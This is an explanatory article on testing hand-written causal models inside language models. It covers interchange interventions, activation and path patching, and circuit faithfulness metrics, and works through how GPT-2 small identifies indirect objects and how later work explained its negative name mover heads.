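# Four case studies of hand-written causal models tested inside language models

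## What does it mean to test a hand-written causal model inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Anyone who has the network's files can read every number inside it, but can learn very little from the numbers alone about how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the network's computation in terms a person can follow. In one method, a researcher guesses at a small algorithm the network might use to solve a task, and writes it as a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules connecting them. The researcher then changes values inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the causal model predicts.

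Four studies from 2022 and 2023 did this, or something close to it, on simple tasks. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, chooses between two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the same network prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense.

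The other two studies used larger networks. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA with extra training in following instructions. The prompt asks for a "yes" if a price lies between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and a "no" otherwise, then gives an amount such as 3.50 dollars. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied the LLaMA models and Pythia, a family of open research models. The text places Alice in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks "Which city does Bob live in?" The correct answer is Bangkok.

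### The parts of a transformer

All of these networks are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each network does this differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for teaching these techniques to non-experts. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the year prompt can stop after "17". Hanna and colleagues left round years out of their data because GPT-2 keeps a year like 1700 as a single token.

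The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position from the first layer to the last. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any point as the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Information therefore stays available to later layers unless some layer cancels it. An activation is any internal value the network computes on a particular input, such as the residual stream at layer 10 at the word "John", or what a single component adds there.

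Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from position $i$ itself and from each earlier position $j$, and turns the comparisons into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then adds to the stream

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the network learned in training. Where a head reads from (the weights $A_{ij}$) and what it copies (the two matrices) are separate matters, and an experiment can disturb one and leave the other alone. A head can never read from a later position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads in all.

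The second kind of component is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and each layer has one. An MLP works on each position separately, so it can combine and transform what is already in the stream at that position but cannot bring in information from other positions. In the year task, an MLP at the final "17" can favour years above 32 only if an attention head has already moved the 32 to that position.

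After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often work with the logits instead of the probabilities. In the two-name task, the natural measure is the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", which is positive when the right name, "Mary", has the higher score.

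### Causal models and alignments

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Input variables depend on no other variables, output variables have no variables that depend on them, and the rest are intermediate variables. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism and holds the variable at a chosen value.

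Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use a logic circuit as an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, are each 0 or 1. $B_1$ is 1 when $A_1$ equals $A_2$, and $B_2$ is 1 when $A_3$ equals $A_4$. The output $C$ is 1 when $B_1$ equals $B_2$. If we hold $B_2$ at 1, $A_3$ and $A_4$ no longer affect $C$, and $C$ is 1 exactly when $A_1$ equals $A_2$.

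A neural network fits the same definition, with its activations as the variables and its arithmetic as the mechanisms. So a researcher can intervene on both the small model and the network and compare the results. The comparison requires an alignment, which is a proposal about which part of the network's activations corresponds to each variable in the small model. An alignment can match one variable to several neurons. The same 2025 paper presents a tiny network for the logic circuit in which two units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both units are zero when the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive otherwise. So $B_1$ corresponds to whether the two units are equal, and neither unit represents it alone. The network also has a second layer of four units that matches nothing in the circuit, which is allowed because a causal model may leave steps out.

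In a language model, the candidate is usually the residual stream at some layer and token, or a few directions within it. Wu and colleagues found their directions by gradient descent, using Boundless Distributed Alignment Search (Boundless DAS).

### One swap, worked through

The central experiment is the interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with the addition of three numbers. Suppose a network takes in $a$, $b$ and $c$ and correctly outputs their sum, and our hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers and then the third, as a person might. The hypothesis has one intermediate variable of interest, $S = a + b$, and the output is $S + c$. Suppose we also suspect that the network stores $S$ at a certain location $L$.

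Suppose the base input, which we run, is (1, 2, 3), and the source input, which we take a value from, is (4, 5, 6). On the base, the causal model has $S = 3$ and outputs 6. On the source, $S = 9$. Running the base with $S$ set to its source value gives 9 + 3 = 12, which is the predicted output.

The researcher then runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activation at $L$. Next, the researcher runs it on (1, 2, 3), replaces the activation at $L$ with the saved one, and lets the later layers compute the output. An output of 12 agrees with the hypothesis. If the output is still 6, the differences between the two inputs do not reach the output through $L$. An output of 15 would suggest that $L$ carries all three numbers from (4, 5, 6).

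One agreement proves little, and this pair happens to be a weak test. Every source number is three larger than its partner in the base, so a location that stored $b + c$ would also produce 12, as 1 + 11. Change the source to (4, 5, 9) and the two possibilities separate: storing $a + b$ still predicts 12, while storing $b + c$ predicts 15. Researchers therefore run many pairs and report the share that come out as predicted, the interchange intervention accuracy or IIA. For one variable $S$ aligned with one location $L$,

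$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\, N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = C_{S \leftarrow s}(b) \,\big].$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base when $L$ has the value it takes on the source, and $C_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the causal model's output under the matching intervention. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The definition in Wu and colleagues covers every combination of inputs and allows several sources at once, so one experiment can set two variables from two different inputs. Trying every combination is seldom practical, so researchers test a sample.

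If the source and the base are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. A score of 1 means that every swap tried came out as predicted. When the only answers are "yes" and "no", many swaps match the prediction by chance, so an IIA should be compared with a baseline rather than with zero. Researchers dispute how much even a high score proves.

### Why right answers are not enough

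Swaps take much more work than testing a network on held-out questions, but they can distinguish between procedures that always give the same answer. For example, $(a + b) + c$ and $a + (b + c)$ give the same result on every input, so no list of questions can reveal which one a network computes. The two procedures differ only in their intermediate value, which is $a + b$ in the first and $b + c$ in the second, so only an experiment on that value can tell them apart.

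Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, deliberately set up a case of this kind. They trained a network with the architecture of GPT-2 small to judge the logical formula "($p$ and $q$) or $r$", using only inputs and correct answers. The formula "($p$ or $r$) and ($q$ or $r$)" has the same truth table, so the network could have learned either. A swap would distinguish them if, for example, only $q$ is true in the base, which makes the answer false, and only $r$ is true in the source. In the first formula, the intermediate variable "$p$ and $q$" is false on the source, so swapping it in leaves the answer false. In the second, the intermediate variable "$p$ or $r$" is true on the source, so swapping it in changes the answer to true.

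The price task has the same structure but more candidates. Wu and colleagues wrote four causal models that all answer every question correctly, so Alpaca's answers alone can't be used to choose between them. The first model has a single intermediate variable, whether the amount is above the lower bound. The second adds another, whether the amount is below the upper bound. The third finds the midpoint of the range and compares the amount's distance from it with half the range's width. The fourth keeps the whole range as one value and checks the amount against it at the end.

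### Where the method came from

Geiger and colleagues gave the procedure its present form in a 2021 paper, with three stages: write a causal model, search for an alignment, and test the alignment with interchange interventions. The swap itself comes from work a year earlier by Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts. The 2021 paper applied the procedure to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. It used pairs of artificial sentences full of quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm had labelled these pairs by working out how the nouns relate, then the noun phrases, and so on up a tree to the full sentences. That algorithm was a ready-made causal model, with an intermediate variable at each branching of the tree.

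Two networks learned the task. One built on BERT, a 2018 transformer from Google, reached 88.5% accuracy on the test set, and an LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 46.3%. For each intermediate variable and each candidate location, the team swapped activations between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, a million swaps. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the result the causal model predicted, and did not report a plain average. The group had to contain at least one pair in which the swap should change the answer, because otherwise a location that did nothing could pass. The BERT network had a sizeable group for almost every variable, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. So even the BERT network matched the causal model on only some sentences.

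The team also compared the swaps with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from activations. Probes detected the relation between the two object noun phrases at nearly every location the team examined, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. An activation can contain information that no later layer uses, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

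### Patching and ablation

Many papers call the same operation activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among its other names. The main difference is that an interchange intervention comes with a causal model that predicts a particular output, while a researcher doing exploratory patching may have no such prediction and only check whether the output changes. For example, a researcher might save the output of one MLP on "The Louvre is in", insert it while the network runs on "The Colosseum is in", and see whether the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris".

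The choice of source prompt determines what the experiment can find. Those two prompts differ only in the landmark, so patching between them locates the parts of the model that deal with landmarks but misses the parts that respond to an English sentence about a place. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and an Italian version of it would instead locate the parts that respond to the language and miss those that deal with landmarks.

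The direction of copying can also change the result. With "Rome" as the behaviour to explain, one can copy activations from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run and see which of them restore "Rome", which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. One can also copy activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and see which of them remove "Rome" (noising). If a later component requires both $A$ and $B$, restoring $A$ alone does nothing, but breaking $A$ alone ruins the answer. If either one is enough, restoring $A$ brings the answer back, but breaking $A$ has no visible effect because $B$ still works. Real transformers contain backup heads that act as substitutes in this way, so a component that looks idle in one experiment may only have had a backup.

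Ordinary patching also can't distinguish a component's direct effect from its effect through later components, because changing one component changes everything downstream of it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which lets the change travel only along chosen paths. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, the logits receive the output that the layer-10 MLP of GPT-2 small would produce if the start year were 1701, while the layer-11 components still receive its normal output.

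Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of routes, with a neat piece of bookkeeping. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream. Written out in full, it computes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0,$$

where $x_0$ to $x_3$ are four copies of the same input, one for each route to the output. To patch the route through both layers, put the source input in place of $x_3$ and leave the other copies alone.

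Ablation removes a component's information without aiming at any particular new answer. The crudest form sets the activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. Mean ablation replaces the activation with an average. In the two-name task, they replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that name three unrelated people. This preserves the information that a name belongs there but removes the information about which name appeared twice. Resample ablation uses the value from a single other input. For example, a head's output on a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie would replace its output on the one about Mary and John.

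### Two routes from hypothesis to test

A researcher can use these tools to start with a causal model and search for where the language model implements it, or to first locate a part of the language model and then work out what it computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call these strategies "what-then-where" and "where-then-what" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

In the price study, Wu and colleagues took the what-then-where approach. They first wrote four causal models, then searched Alpaca's activations for places that behave like the models' intermediate variables, and scored the matches by IIA. The advantage is that each model makes a definite prediction for every swap, so the results can contradict it. The weakness is that, as Méloux and colleagues note, nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. If the network uses an algorithm that isn't among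 the candidates, the highest-scoring candidate will be wrong.

The two-name and year studies worked in the opposite direction. Both teams started at the logits and used path patching to find the components that affect them directly, then the components that affect those, and so on backwards. This gave them a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly does the task. They also described an algorithm in words. The one for the two-name task has three steps: find the names that have appeared, discard any name that appeared twice, and output the one left over. The researchers then matched groups of components to steps by looking at where heads attend and by running experiments designed for each supposed function.

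The main check on a circuit is its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour. The researcher leaves the circuit running on the real input, ablates or patches everything outside it, and measures how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average that change over many inputs and treat zero as the ideal, though they found that requiring exactly zero on every input means including nearly the whole network in the circuit. They also say that this kind of test shows which parts matter but not what those parts compute. A circuit could therefore pass even if the written explanation of its heads were wrong. IIA has roughly the opposite limitation. It tests whether a location behaves like a given variable, but can leave open which heads and MLPs put the value there.

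Feng and Steinhardt's study of Alice and Bob falls between the two. They proposed at the outset that the network attaches an abstract tag, called a binding ID, to each entity and the same tag to its attribute, then answers a question by finding the attribute whose tag matches. They derived two predictions from this mechanism, rather than writing it as a causal model to score with IIA or tracing a circuit. If the activations above "France" hold only the country and its tag, then overwriting them with the activations above the first country of another text, say Italy, should change the answer for Alice to Rome and leave the answer for Bob unchanged. If the network looks up attributes by tag, then swapping the positions of the two countries' activations, with each keeping its tag, should leave both answers unchanged.

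## How does GPT-2 small choose between two names?

Wang and colleagues generated test sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" from 15 templates. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. All of these words are single tokens in GPT-2, so sentences from the same template have their tokens in the same positions. Each sentence introduces two people and then mentions one of them again as the giver. The giver can be the first or second person introduced, so a rule like "pick the first name" would fail.

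Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The study examines why GPT-2 scores Mary above John and leaves aside why it outputs a name at all.

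In the example, the three-step algorithm finds the names (Mary, John, John), drops John because it is repeated, and outputs Mary. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads carry out this algorithm. Roughly, some heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before, and where. Other heads move this information to the final "to", where the network makes its prediction. There the information steers a last group of heads away from the first "John" and towards "Mary", which they copy to the output. The team found these heads in reverse order, starting from the output.

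### The heads that copy the name

The team first looked for heads that affect the logits directly. For each head, they ran GPT-2 on a two-name sentence but replaced the head's output at the final "to" with its output on a matching sentence about three unrelated people, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". That sentence has no repeated name, so the replacement doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John.

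The team patched only the direct paths to the logits. They held every other head at its original output and recomputed only the MLPs, so the change could reach the logits along the residual stream or through MLPs, but not through another head. They averaged the effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, made much difference. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. Replacing the outputs of heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

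Wang and colleagues call heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 name mover heads. From the final "to", these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, which is "Mary" in the example. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that they copy whatever name they attend to. Across 500 samples, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

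That correlation could be peculiar to these sentences, so the team also tested what the heads' weights do to names in general. They took the residual stream at a name token just after the first MLP and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices. The product is what the head would write if it attended only to that name. They then converted the product into logits and checked whether the original name was among the top five tokens. The head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which it was. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

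This is probably the best-supported part of the account, since the causal effect, the attention pattern and the weights all fit the same description. But it covers only step 3. A head that copies whatever it attends to would copy "John" if it attended to that name, so something must direct its attention to "Mary".

### The heads that steer attention away from John

Earlier heads can influence a name mover through its values, its keys or its query. The values seemed to need no further explanation, because the name movers copy what they read. The keys at "Mary" come from early in the sentence, before any name repeats, so they probably contain little that is specific to the task. Wang and colleagues therefore focused on the query, which the name movers compute at the final "to". They repeated the path patching experiment, but let each head's replaced output reach only the name movers' queries.

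Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) caused a significant drop. When the team patched all four at once, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The team named them S-inhibition heads because they normally suppress attention to the subject of the sentence. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) found the same connection by another method, with S-inhibition heads as the strongest input to the name movers' queries.

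The S-inhibition heads act at the final "to" and mostly attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They could write the name itself, so that the name movers avoid any "John" token, or the position where "John" first occurred, so that the name movers avoid that position whatever name is there. The paper calls these the token signal and the position signal.

To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 on the original sentence but replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from an altered sentence, then let all later layers run normally. The altered sentences change which name repeats, where it first appears, or both. The table illustrates the six cases with the Mary and John sentence. The logit differences are averages over the dataset, and a negative number means that "John" now gets a higher logit than "Mary".

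| Sentence that supplies the S-inhibition outputs | Place of the repeated name among the first two | Repeated name | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went…, John gave… | second | John | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Bob went…, Bob gave… | second | neither | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary went…, Mary gave… | second | Mary | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary went…, John gave… | first | John | −0.99 |
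| When Bob and Alice went…, Bob gave… | first | neither | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John went…, Mary gave… | first | Mary | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results fairly well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal matches the original sentence and −1 if it points to the other name. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 if the repeated name is the original one, 0 if it is unrelated, and −1 if it is the other name. Position affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name does. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

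The fourth row is the most informative. Its source sentence repeats "John", just as the original does, so a causal model whose intermediate variable is "the repeated name" predicts that the swap will change nothing, but the network switches to "John". The three-step algorithm doesn't specify how the network represents the name it drops. The S-inhibition heads pass on some information about the name itself, but mostly a pointer to its position. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) later looked for individual directions in the activations that carry this position.

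The pointer seems to encode relative position. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition outputs with those from sentences with a longer opening, which moves both occurrences of the repeated name later but keeps the distance between them the same. The logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 without the swap. A signal that encoded the absolute position of the first "John" should have sent the name movers to the wrong place. Wang and colleagues expect most of the signal to be the distance between the two occurrences, but they don't claim to know exactly what it is.

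### The heads that detect the repetition

The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from what earlier heads wrote at the second "John". Another round of path patching, this time into the S-inhibition heads' values, found four heads with a significant effect. Two of them attend to the first "John", and two attend to the word after it.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" back to the first. The paper calls them duplicate token heads and proposes that they write the position of the earlier occurrence into the stream at the later one. As a check outside the task, the team ran GPT-2 on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Both heads were among the three that attended most strongly from a token to its earlier copy, so they respond to repeated tokens in general, not only names.

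Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". This is the usual pattern of an induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises B's logit, which helps the model continue repeated phrases. It finds B using information about A that an earlier head wrote at B's position. Wang and colleagues looked for these earlier heads by patching paths into the induction heads' keys at "went", and found 2.2 and 4.11. These previous token heads attend mainly to the token before the current one, and had the highest scores for doing so on the random sequences.

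On the same sequences, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the strongest induction attention pattern and the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token. So they are ordinary induction heads by the usual tests. But predicting "went" does not help with the two-name task. The S-inhibition heads use the location instead, which an induction head can supply because where it attends depends on where the first "John" is. Anyone who labelled 5.5 and 6.9 from their behaviour on repeated text alone would have missed this second use.

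The team then tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads are the source of the position signal. They replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the position signal was different. The resulting drop in the logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used different names but kept the positions the same, the drop was less than 8% as large. The position signal therefore passes through the duplicate token and induction heads, and the token signal must mostly reach the S-inhibition heads by another route. An obvious candidate is the second "John", which the S-inhibition heads attend to directly.

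Three more heads affect the result through the S-inhibition heads' keys, which help determine where those heads attend. Head 0.10 is a "fuzzy" duplicate token head, which attends to the first "John" but also to words in between. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 are fuzzy induction heads: 5.8 puts less than 0.1 of its attention on "went", and 5.9 also attends to words before the first "John". The paper suggests that all three amplify the position signal. The evidence for these heads is weaker than for the main heads, and 0.10 did not stand out on the random sequences. In ordinary web text, 0.10 mostly attends to the current token, but it attends to earlier tokens when the current one is a repeated name.

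### Heads that oppose the answer, and heads that stand in

The two heads that lower the logit difference, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names much as the name movers do, but they make the name they attend to less likely. Wang and colleagues call them negative name mover heads. To test this behaviour, they reversed the sign of the heads' output in the copy score calculation and got a score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculate that the two heads help the model to hedge, since training heavily penalises confident wrong answers, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

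The team ablated all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the network should have lost most of its preference for "Mary" if these heads do most of the copying.

They then repeated the first path patching experiment on the damaged network. Heads that had previously contributed little now had large direct effects on the logits. The negative name movers also became less negative, and one of them, head 10.7, now had a positive effect on the right answer. The compensation therefore came partly from this change in the negative name movers and partly from new heads copying the name.

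Wang and colleagues added eight of the newly important heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They kept heads that weren't already in another group and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they acknowledge was arbitrary. The eight heads didn't all behave alike. Before the ablation, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 already behaved much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both, 11.2 preferred the first "John", and 9.7 attended to the second "John".

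The authors guess that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that still work with parts missing, but they did not test this. Whatever their cause, the backups make ablation less reliable as a way to measure how much the network depends on a component. Here, ablation would have suggested that the network hardly depends on the three heads that contribute most directly to the right answer.

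### Does the circuit account for the whole network?

Path patching had produced a list of attention heads and a proposed role for each. To test the whole list, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it and measured how well the model still chose between the names. Their circuit includes each head only at the token positions where it performs its role, so they also ablated the listed heads at all other positions. The circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

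They computed the averages for mean ablation from the three-person sentences. Every two-name sentence repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still contain the information that a name was repeated. They also computed a separate average for each template, so that a head's replacement value would keep the right grammatical information for its position.

Let $M$ be the full network, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference over the two-name sentences. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with the set of heads $K$ also ablated. The paper proposes three criteria.

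For faithfulness, this gap should be small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|.$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full network's 3.56, which gives the paper's headline figure of 87%. But *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* later reported that such scores depend heavily on the ablation method.

Faithfulness can't detect missing backups. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them to get the answer. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentioned only one would be wrong about what happens when that one fails. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the network to stay similar when both suffer the same damage. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, this incompleteness score should be small:

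$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If $C$ is only one of the two identical circuits and $K$ is all of $C$, then $C \setminus K$ is empty and fails the task, while $M \setminus K$ still contains the other circuit and succeeds, so the score is large, as it should be.

A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and then whole classes, such as all the name movers, and both kinds gave small scores. They then searched greedily for bad cases, building each set one head at a time to make the score as large as possible. This search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full network's original logit difference. The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence. One of the sets contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Most of the sets mix classes in this way, and Wang and colleagues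 could not work out from them what the circuit was missing.

Minimality is a check for heads that don't belong. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which this score is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

The set $K$ is needed because some heads are redundant. A backup name mover, for example, may change very little until the ordinary name movers are ablated. Every head in the circuit scored at least 1% of the full network's logit difference, but the scores varied widely. With the other two duplicate token heads already ablated, ablating head 0.1 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Ablating the weakest backups, 9.0 and 11.9, only lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41.

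The minimality score also doesn't reflect the direction of the change. With the other two name movers removed, ablating head 9.6 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which is odd for a head that supposedly copies the right name. The appendix that lists these numbers also gives the intact circuit's logit difference as 2.62, which would be 74% of the full network's score. The paper doesn't reconcile this with the 87%.

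For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a "naive" circuit from the 13 most obvious heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It has no negative or backup name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so by that measure it did better than the full 26-head circuit, probably because it omits heads that hurt the answer as well as heads that help. In the full circuit, ablating the two negative name movers raises the logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07, so leaving them out can offset the loss of many helpful heads.

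The naive circuit did much worse on completeness. Without its name movers, it has no heads left to copy the name, whereas the full network performs almost as well without them. Removing random sets of heads showed the same weakness. But the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits, so the extra 13 heads help with the easier completeness tests and make little difference to the hardest one.

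### Prompts that repeat both names

If GPT-2 finds the right name by rejecting the repeated one, it should struggle when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces the pair and the one in which John gives something away. A reader who follows the meaning will still answer "Mary", since John is the giver. But step 2 of the algorithm would drop both names and leave nothing to output.

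On these passages, GPT-2 gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the ordinary sentences, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. To check whether any extra sentence would cause these errors, the team ran a control in which the added sentence mentions John instead, so that John appears three times and Mary once. The error rate was 0.4%, and the logit difference was 3.64, slightly higher than on the ordinary sentences.

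The control makes this good evidence that GPT-2 relies on repetition. It also shows a limit of the three-step algorithm, because GPT-2 still gave the right name the higher probability in more than three quarters of the passages where the algorithm has no answer. In these passages, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Neither the original sentences nor the three-person ones repeat more than one name, and the authors did not work out how GPT-2 still usually picks the right one when both are repeated. They also concede that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

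### What the authors left unexplained

The circuit consists entirely of attention heads, and the main experiments left every MLP running, so the 87% is what the 26 heads recover with all 12 MLPs active. A brief set of ablations suggests that the MLPs are essential. Ablating the first MLP alone reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other single MLP had little effect, but ablating all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the network gave the wrong name the higher logit. Wang and colleagues did not investigate what the MLPs contribute.

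They also could not fully explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". This gap is serious because these heads link detecting the repeated name to choosing between the names. Using path patching, they found no head with a significant direct effect on the S-inhibition heads' queries, and the three fuzzy heads that act through the keys are among the least understood in the circuit.

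Earlier in the circuit, the team did not check how the weights of the duplicate token heads recognise a match, or whether those heads copy position information. They also did not study how an induction head's output becomes a position signal. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda published a list of open questions from two of the paper's authors, Alexandre Variengien and Arthur Conmy. The questions include how the network computes the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name, if distance is the right description, and what conditions make backup heads take over.

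The paper has only preliminary evidence about other networks. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, a small set of heads again affects the logits directly, but not all of them attend to the two names. According to Conmy's notes in the same list, GPT-Neo, which is the same size as GPT-2 small, does the task through a composition of MLPs, components that the GPT-2 small circuit leaves out.

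## What did later work change in the account of the two-name task?

Wang and colleagues' circuit became a standard test case, and later researchers have mostly accepted its list of heads and their roles. They have found a purpose for the two heads that make the right answer less likely, and have partly separated the two signals that the S-inhibition heads carry. The claim that 26 heads account for the network's behaviour has held up less well, because the score supporting it varies with the method of measurement and the circuit does not account for most of GPT-2 small's mistakes.

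### Why two heads oppose the right answer

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, help the model hedge. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that its main function is to lower the logit of a word that earlier parts of the network predict and that is already in the text. The head does this by attending back to that word.

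For example, after "All's fair in love and", simple copying would suggest "love". Lowering the logit of "love" leaves more probability for "war". In the two-name task, the name movers in layer 9 write "Mary" into the stream at the final "to", and head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it as it would any other copied prediction. Copying gives the right answer in this task, so the head makes the correct name less likely, but over ordinary text it slightly improves GPT-2's predictions.

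The weights support this description for most of the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. The team also gave the head a query representing the prediction of a particular token and compared its attention to every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the head attended most to the token being predicted.

To estimate how much of the head's work this covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept only what it reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the network was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowers those tokens' logits. They then computed

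$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{ablated}}},$$

where $\bar{D}_{\text{kept}}$ is the average distance (KL divergence) between GPT-2's normal output probabilities and those with only copy suppression left in the head. $\bar{D}_{\text{ablated}}$ is the same distance when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect altogether. The result was 76.9%.

Wang and colleagues described the behaviour correctly, and their guess about hedging was close, since copy suppression does make the model less overconfident. The 2023 study doesn't explain how strongly the head acts in different contexts, and that question remains open.

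### What happens when the name movers are gone

Copy suppression also partly explains a puzzling result from 2022, when ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Without the name movers, little in the residual stream predicts "Mary", so the negative heads have little to suppress. The ablation therefore reduces both the support for the right name and the suppression of it, and these effects partly cancel.

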